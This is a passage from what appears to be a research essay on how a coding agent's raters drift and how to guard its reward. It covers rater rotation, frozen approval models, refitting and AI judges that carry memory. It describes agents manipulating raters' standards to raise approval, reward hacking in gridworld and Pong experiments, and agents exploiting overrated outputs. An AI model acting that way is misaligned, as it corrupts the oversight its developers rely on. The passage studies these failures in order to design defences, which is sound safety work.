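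| Ratings per person | Average displacement once it settles | Displacement of each person on leaving | People needed in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 2 | 250 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 5 | 100 |
| 5,000 (no replacement) | Still rising after three months | 50 | 10 |

In every row, the number of people multiplied by their displacement on leaving is 500. Each rating moves the rater by 0.01 on average, whoever that is, so replacement protects the agent's training by spreading the same total change over more people. This may still be better, since a thousand people whose standards have barely moved could do less harm than ten whose standards have moved a long way. But those thousand people will review other code, and some may later apply to rate again.

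The right limit depends mainly on how quickly raters get used to what they read. If $\alpha$ were a hundred times smaller, a limit of 5,000 ratings would hold the average at the same 0.29, so the company wouldn't need to replace anyone within the three months. The company would have to measure its raters' drift before it could choose a limit sensibly.

Newcomers may also arrive with expectations that have already moved, perhaps from using the agent at home or copying their colleagues. If they start with a share $s$ of the group's current displacement, the 50-rating limit holds the average at about $0.29/(1-s)$. This is 0.57 if they start halfway there and 2.9 if they start nine-tenths of the way. If they start at the group's own level, replacement doesn't slow the drift at all. On Chatbot Arena, even first-time voters became harder to satisfy over the months, so newcomers' expectations may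 not stay fixed.

Training new raters can undo the benefit in the same way. A company would naturally show newcomers some recently scored patches and correct them until they agreed with the group, but this would teach them the drifted standard. Training them on anchor items from the first week is safer but takes time. With a limit of 50 ratings per person, the company would need 1,000 raters to collect its 50,000 ratings, and having each one score 20 anchor items first would add 20,000 practice ratings. Skipping this step would leave more noise in the scores. If raters' generosity varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the averages of two randomly chosen groups of ten will typically differ by about 0.2 points even when nobody's standard has moved.

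### Evidence from inspectors and auditors

Auditing offers evidence about fresh reviewers, although auditors have relationships with the people they check, which raters don't have with an agent. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations than teams new to it, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The study compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the tendency of violations to fall with each successive audit.

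The study can't show why returning auditors reported less. They might have become friendly with the managers, or they might have kept looking for the kinds of problem they found last time. Nobody knows the true number of violations, so a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate. The auditing company also didn't assign auditors at random, though it says it chose them mainly for their languages, availability and qualifications. Short and colleagues recommend regular rotation.

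Their other results show that a company could easily lose more than it gained by replacing raters. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations, so a fresh team with two fewer courses would lose nearly all the advantage of being fresh. Their fitted curve also implies that a team whose longest-serving member has one year of experience reports about 7% more violations than a team with none, though further years add less. Moving experienced auditors between factories keeps the skills that would be lost by hiring beginners. The company could similarly exchange raters with another firm whose agent writes quite differently, if it could find one.

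The evidence on financial auditors is mixed. US rules require audit firms to periodically change the partner who leads a public company's audit. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied a large sample of US companies from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audit quality declined, on average, the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look helped. Audits took more hours after a mandatory change, which fits the idea that new partners need time to learn about a client.

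Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found some support for a fresh look. After a change of partner, companies misstated their accounts about as often as before, but restatements, which correct earlier accounts, were discovered and announced more often. The two studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. A new reviewer may notice old mistakes that a predecessor accepted, but be no better at preventing new ones. If code review works the same way, the company could gain from having newcomers occasionally re-examine approved patches, even if it kept its regular raters.

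Data from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, link major restatements to a recent change of auditor, but they don't show that the new auditor found the errors. *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* reports that, from 2005 to 2024, an average of 29% of companies with major restatements had switched auditors in the preceding year, compared with 11% of all companies. Companies with troubled accounts may be more likely to lose or dismiss their auditors. The figures also cover changes of auditor in general, not mandatory changes of partner.

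Gipper and colleagues also found evidence that audit firms use "shadowing" to prepare for a change of lead partner. The company could do the same by having each newcomer work alongside an experienced rater for a few days. The newcomer would learn useful things, such as which tests tend to hide bugs, but might also pick up the experienced rater's tolerance for long functions. To avoid this, newcomers could learn how to find faults from the experienced rater and how heavily to penalize each one from the first-week anchors.

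## Frozen approval models

Replacing raters slows the drift in their standards, but the agent still trains on whatever standard the current raters have. A company can instead fit a model to its raters' scores, stop updating it, and use it to supply the approval. Until the company refits the model, the agent's influence on the raters cannot change its reward.

### The arrow that freezing removes

The company would go through five stages:

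1. The raters score the agent's actions for a limited period. Ten people scoring eighty actions a day would produce 4,000 scores in the first week.
2. The company trains an approval model to predict those scores.
3. It fixes the model's weights.
4. The agent trains on the fixed model's approval.
5. The company decides when to collect new ratings and *refit* the model.

The standard way of tuning language models on human preferences already includes the first four stages.

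When people supply the approval directly, an action can affect later approval through the rater:

$$a_i \to h_{i+1} \to r_{i+1}^A$$

Freezing the approval model removes the second arrow. The next approval depends on the situation, the action and the model's weights $\phi$, which the company froze before the agent took action $a_i$. Even an agent trained on its total approval over a month would have no control incentive on the raters, as long as the company did not refit the model that month. In the rater model with $c=0.1$, the far-sighted learner would stop writing overconfident notes, because shifting the raters' standards would no longer raise its approval. Freezing also fixes the comparison between checkpoints A and B, because a model that had learned the first day's scores would give both 6.00 on every day of the month.

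The first arrow is still there. If the raters keep reading the agent's notes, perhaps to monitor its work or because they use the agent themselves, they keep changing. A refit then creates a new path:

$$a_i \to h \to \phi' \to r_j^A$$

Here $h$ is the raters' state when the company collects the new ratings, $\phi'$ is the refitted weights and $j$ is any step after the refit. A rater whose standard has slipped now affects every approval until the next refit, including approvals of work the rater never sees. One-step training gives the agent no credit for this effect on later approvals. But if the company keeps whichever checkpoint scores best after a refit, it may favour the one that shaped the raters' new standards.

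### What the model freezes in

A fitted model combines the judgements of people in different states. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write this as a mixture. Suppose that a rater in state $h$ compares two outputs, $y$ and $y'$, and gives each an unspoken score $r(y\mid h)$ or $r(y'\mid h)$. The probability that the rater prefers $y$ is

$$p_h(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y\mid h)-r(y'\mid h)\big)$$

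where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The approval model learns from the average over all the states in the data:

$$\bar p(y\succ y')=\mathbb{E}_h\big[p_h(y\succ y')\big]$$

An approval model fitted to ratings from different times may learn an average that doesn't match anyone's preference at any time. If raters prefer the plainer of two notes 70% of the time in the first week and 40% in the twelfth, a model fitted equally to both weeks will predict that they prefer it 55% of the time.

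Moods that vary at random from person to person and day to day mostly cancel out when there are many ratings. A shared shift doesn't. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the ratings comes from people whose state has changed their preference by $\delta$, and the rest comes from people with the original preference $p_0$. The average is then

$$\bar p=(1-f)\,p_0+f\,(p_0+\delta)=p_0+f\delta$$

If a fifth of the ratings have shifted by 15 percentage points, the average shifts by 3 points, however many ratings the company collects. The shift can also be hard to measure when raters share working conditions. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 raters then provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less certain but leaves the average shift at 3 points.

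Training can then enlarge a small shift. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% changes the fitted difference in reward by about $\Delta r=0.12$. Developers usually add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that keeps the agent close to its starting point. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of the favoured output by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=0.1$, chosen here for illustration, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. An agent that would have written two kinds of note equally often would then write the favoured kind 77% of the time.

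Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on raters stressed by distressing material, who they suspect might come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They present a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but haven't measured an effect. Their proposed pilot would compare three versions of one open model to check that their measures of emotional style work, but it couldn't show that raters' states had caused any difference between the versions. The arithmetic doesn't depend on stress, though, and applies equally to ten raters who have all become used to long functions.

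Developers often test an approval model on ratings they held back from its training data. If those ratings come from the same people who rated the training data, they contain the same shift in standards, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the test can't reveal it. To detect the shift, developers would need some ratings from people outside the group.

The rater model gives a particularly simple mixture. Averaging its approval formula over raters with different expectations $m$ gives

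$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(x-m-b)^2\big]=-(x-\bar m-b)^2-\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average expectation. The fitted model therefore gives its highest score to notes at $\bar m+b$. If half the ratings come from newcomers and half from people displaced by 2.0, the model's favourite note moves by 1.0.

### How much drift each refit adds

Take the version of the rater model in which nothing pulls raters back. The company fits the approval model on the first day, when expectations are at zero, and the agent learns to write every note at 0.5. The raters keep reading these notes. Each note closes 2% of the remaining gap between what they expect and what they read, so after $n$ notes their expectations have moved by

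$$0.5\,(1-0.98^{\,n})$$

With a frozen approval model, the raters' standards shift by 0.43 after 100 notes and by almost exactly 0.5 after 1,000. Under continuous rating, they shift by 1.0 and 10 over the same numbers of notes, because the agent adjusts after every rating and stays 0.5 ahead of the raters.

Each refit matches the approval model to the raters' new expectations. The agent then moves to 0.5 above those, and the raters start to catch up again. The table's figures hold if the company collects the new ratings quickly at the end of each interval, and they include any refit due after the last note.

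| Source of approval | Raters' displacement after 5,000 notes | Approval model's displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous rating | 50 | No separate model |
| Refit every 100 notes | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Refit every 1,000 notes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Refit only on people who have never seen the agent | 0.5 | 0 |
| No refit | 0.5 | 0 |

If the company waits long enough between refits for raters to catch up, each refit on the regular raters adds about 0.5, no matter how much longer the company waits. The total therefore depends mostly on the number of refits.

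Refitting the model only on people who have never seen the agent adds no shift, provided they arrive with the original expectations. If newcomers' expectations have already shifted half as far as the regular raters', repeated refits at long intervals move the model towards 0.5. This is still a much smaller shift than refitting on the regular raters produces.

The company could also keep all its old ratings and add a batch of new ones, always the same size, at each refit. With 1,000 notes between refits, the first refit moves the model by 0.25, the second by 0.17 and the third by 0.125. After fifty refits the model has moved by about 1.8, compared with 25 if each refit had used only the latest ratings. The drift becomes very slow but never quite stops. However, the model is trained on an ever larger mixture of standards, and most of its data concern work the agent no longer produces.

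The raters still become dissatisfied after the model is frozen. They get used to notes at 0.5 and start to want notes at 1.0. They would now score the agent's notes at $-0.25$, while the frozen model still gives those notes a perfect zero. The company has to decide which score to believe, and it can't use the rater model to do so, because that model contains no measure of whether the code works.

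### When the agent changes but the model doesn't

A frozen model also becomes less accurate as the agent's work changes. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on comparisons between short clips of the agents' behaviour, normally collected throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, the agents generally did poorly. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. The comparisons in this test came from the tasks' true rewards, so drifting human standards can't explain the failure.

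In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse why a frozen approval model can become less accurate as the agent changes. An approval model is usually too simple to reproduce human judgement everywhere, so fitting some outputs better means fitting others worse. It fits best the kinds of output that are common in its data, which come from the agent before training. As the agent changes, other kinds become common, and the model fits those less well. Even unlimited ratings of the old outputs wouldn't solve this.

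Their remedy is to refit the model without collecting any new ratings. Each old comparison gets a weight

$$w=\frac{\pi^{\text{now}}(y)\;\pi^{\text{now}}(y')}{\pi^{\text{old}}(y)\;\pi^{\text{old}}(y')}$$

where $\pi^{\text{now}}(y)$ and $\pi^{\text{old}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the current agent and the original one would write $y$. Comparisons between outputs that the agent has become more likely to write therefore count for more. For the company, this kind of refit would have a useful property, because every judgement would still date from the first week and no later change in the raters could enter the model.

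Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries written by a small language model. A larger reward model was used in place of human judges to label the data and score the results. Summaries from ordinary training beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. One reweighted refit raised this to 71.4%, and two raised it to 73.6%.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the reweighting. At each refit, the method also changes the penalty that keeps the agent near its starting point to one that keeps it near its most recent version. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and two refits won 71.7%, but changing the penalty while keeping the original reward model won 67.5%. The weights also varied very little, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating. A pair that had become a billion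 billion times more likely would count only about 4% more than a pair whose probability hadn't changed.

Reweighting also can't supply judgements that nobody made. If the agent starts to use a programming technique that appears in none of the first-week patches, no weighting of those patches will show what raters think of it. Another method in the same experiments refitted the model on the agent's newer outputs, using artificial labels instead of human ones. Ackermann and colleagues' own version of that method won only 57.1% of the time, with large differences between runs, so refitting on recent outputs doesn't guarantee an improvement.

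Another reason to refit the approval model eventually is that an agent may discover a kind of note the model overrates. A human rater who saw such notes repeatedly might recognize the trick, but a frozen model will overrate them every time. This can happen under one-step training because each note earns its extra reward immediately.

The company needs a way to tell an outdated model from drifting raters, because both make the raters disagree with the model. Having the raters rescore patches saved from the first week can help. If they still agree with the model about those patches but disagree about recent ones, the model has probably become outdated as the agent changed, and the company could ask newcomers to score recent patches and refit the model on their scores. If they disagree about the old patches too, the raters have probably changed, and the company should find out why before it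 refits the model to their new standard.

### Keeping people to their first preferences

Freezing an approval model also lets the raters' first preferences override their later ones. Carroll and colleagues study an objective that does this by scoring every future step by what the person wanted at the beginning. They show that it can go wrong in two ways, even though it seems to remove any reason to influence people, because changes in their preferences can't change the score.

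The first is *lock-in*. Suppose that Bob, from their earlier example, is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy under those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happened to recover, the system would steer him back to believing them, even though he no longer wanted this. Periodic refitting might not help, because Bob will ask for the same material as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist. A company that fits its model in the twelfth week could similarly lock in its raters' tolerance for long functions, which they acquired from the agent.

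The second problem is that the system may change people's preferences by giving them what they first wanted. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but if he became a poet, he would find that he dislikes the life.

The best policy by the standard of Derek's initial ambition is to keep encouraging him. This changes his preferences, and by his new preferences each further step as a poet is worth $-10$. Thirty such steps total $-300$, but the same policy still scores highest under a model of his original ambition. One-step training doesn't solve the problem here, because encouragement is also the best action when only the current step counts. If the objective instead added up Derek's own scores as his preferences changed, the best policy would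 be to leave him alone.

Something similar could happen with code. In the first week, the raters might love ambitious redesigns, and the approval model would learn this. After two months of maintaining the redesigned code, they might wish the agent had made smaller changes, but the frozen model would still reward redesigns. Their later opinion would be better informed because they had lived with the results. MONA relies on overseers to foresee such consequences, so good foresight in the first week would have prevented the problem, but freezing the model makes the effects of poor foresight last longer.

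### Losing what raters learn

Raters who change their minds are often right to do so. Some practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study began with a strict rule about proper nouns and relaxed it after seeing real outputs. A model fitted to their first few grades would have enforced a rule they soon considered too strict. Similarly, a rater who learned in the second week that a certain kind of test hides bugs couldn't pass this on to a model frozen in the first week.

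Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any formula based only on people's scores could separate learning of this kind from unwanted influence. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Diana's scores before and after the change are the same as Bob's, and so are the possible actions and their effects. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana. Any formula based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

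The company can also check some claims about code. If experienced raters say a certain kind of test hides bugs, the company can look for bugs in code that passes such tests. If it finds them, it could add the warning to the scoring guide, have newcomers score patches with the new guide, and refit the model on their scores. This would preserve a lesson that people can write down and check, without also importing the regular raters' new tastes. It would work less well for skills that raters can't explain, or for questions such as how much a long function matters.

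### A learned approver with no observed hacking

Heath's gridworld experiments test, on a small scale, replacing ideal approval with a fitted model. In the best run with a learned approver, the agent showed no reward hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. It did neither about 88% of the time. An agent given ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5% of the time. Heath didn't rerun the experiments with ideal approval and ordinary training, so those figures come from data released with MONA.

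In the best run, the approver's classifiers were trained on 512 examples and *calibrated*, meaning that Heath adjusted their outputs to work better as probabilities. Most settings had only one run, so luck may have affected which setting did best.

Heath acknowledges that the approver might have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent, including hacking. A fairer test would be to train the agent until it performed the intended task almost as often as it does with ideal approval, and then count the hacks. Until someone runs that test, zero hacking at 11.9% competence is weak evidence that a fitted model can safely replace a better overseer.

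The experiment also can't show whether freezing protects against drift, because it involved no human raters. It does show a practical problem: a real frozen approval model starts with errors, while the rater model assumes it reproduces the first day's standard perfectly. If the company's approval model misjudges many patches on the first day, it could do more harm than ten people whose standards slowly drift.

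### AI approvers that remember

Instead of fitting its own model, a company could use an existing language model to judge each action. But that model's developers trained it on human ratings or on other models' judgements, which may themselves have shifted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that one of the open models in their proposed pilot was trained on GPT-4o's preferences. If GPT-4o had absorbed its raters' biases, it could have passed them on to a model that those raters never saw.

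A language model with fixed weights can also give the same patch different scores, because its answer depends on its whole input. If the input contains only the current action and the scoring instructions, the approver has no memory of earlier actions. If it also contains earlier patches, previous scores or a summary of the agent's past work, that material serves as the rater state $h$. The agent's action then affects the approver's memory, which affects the next approval, as it would with a person.

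Recent studies have found that earlier cases shown to a model can influence its approval decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separately varied the facts of the earlier cases and their recorded outcomes. The facts produced a contrast effect, so weak earlier cases would make the current one look better. The outcomes acted in the opposite direction, so a record of rejections would make another rejection more likely. An agent whose poor patches had all been approved could benefit from both effects, because its next patch would look good by comparison and its record would make another approval more likely.

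The same paper describes a 2026 study by Temkit in which the positive or negative tone of earlier turns in a conversation changed how 12 language models judged the same item. The effect was largest for items the models were uncertain about. In code review, these might be the redesigns whose value is hardest to foresee, and MONA relies most on the approver's judgement for those.

An item's earlier scores can also influence its new score. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues showing this in AI judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes how an old score can end up in a judge's input by accident, for example as a tag on a revised document or a result from an earlier round of self-evaluation. If the agent revised a rejected patch and the file still contained the old score, the approver might underrate the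 improvement.

The order of arguments can affect a model's verdict even within a single case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models acted as judges in legal disputes. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments nearly always made the verdicts vary much more than when the models decided without any arguments. This could matter to a company that puts several patches into one request to save money, although it doesn't involve memory between cases.

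Removing all earlier cases could make the approver less accurate. Chen and Zhang (2025) found that decisions based on retrieved precedents matched the correct answers better than decisions based on general rules in most of the communities they studied. The company could keep some of this benefit by using the same few examples every time. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding a scored reference example to a judge's input to keep its scale steady, though it picks the example at random. If the company always used the same first-week patches with their original scores, the examples would become part of the frozen approver, and the agent's later work could not change them.

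A company that rents its approval model from another firm may not control the weights. The provider might replace the model without changing its name, which would amount to a refit that the company didn't choose and might not notice. Using a fixed version avoids this, if the provider offers one. Otherwise, regularly rescoring anchor items should reveal any large change.

Influence is much easier to measure in an AI approver than in a person. The company can have the model score the same patch with and without the agent's earlier work in the input, and repeat this over many patches to average out random variation. The average difference is the effect of the earlier work on the approver's scores. If the effect is too large, the company can delete that work from the input, but it can't erase a human approver's memory of three months of patches.
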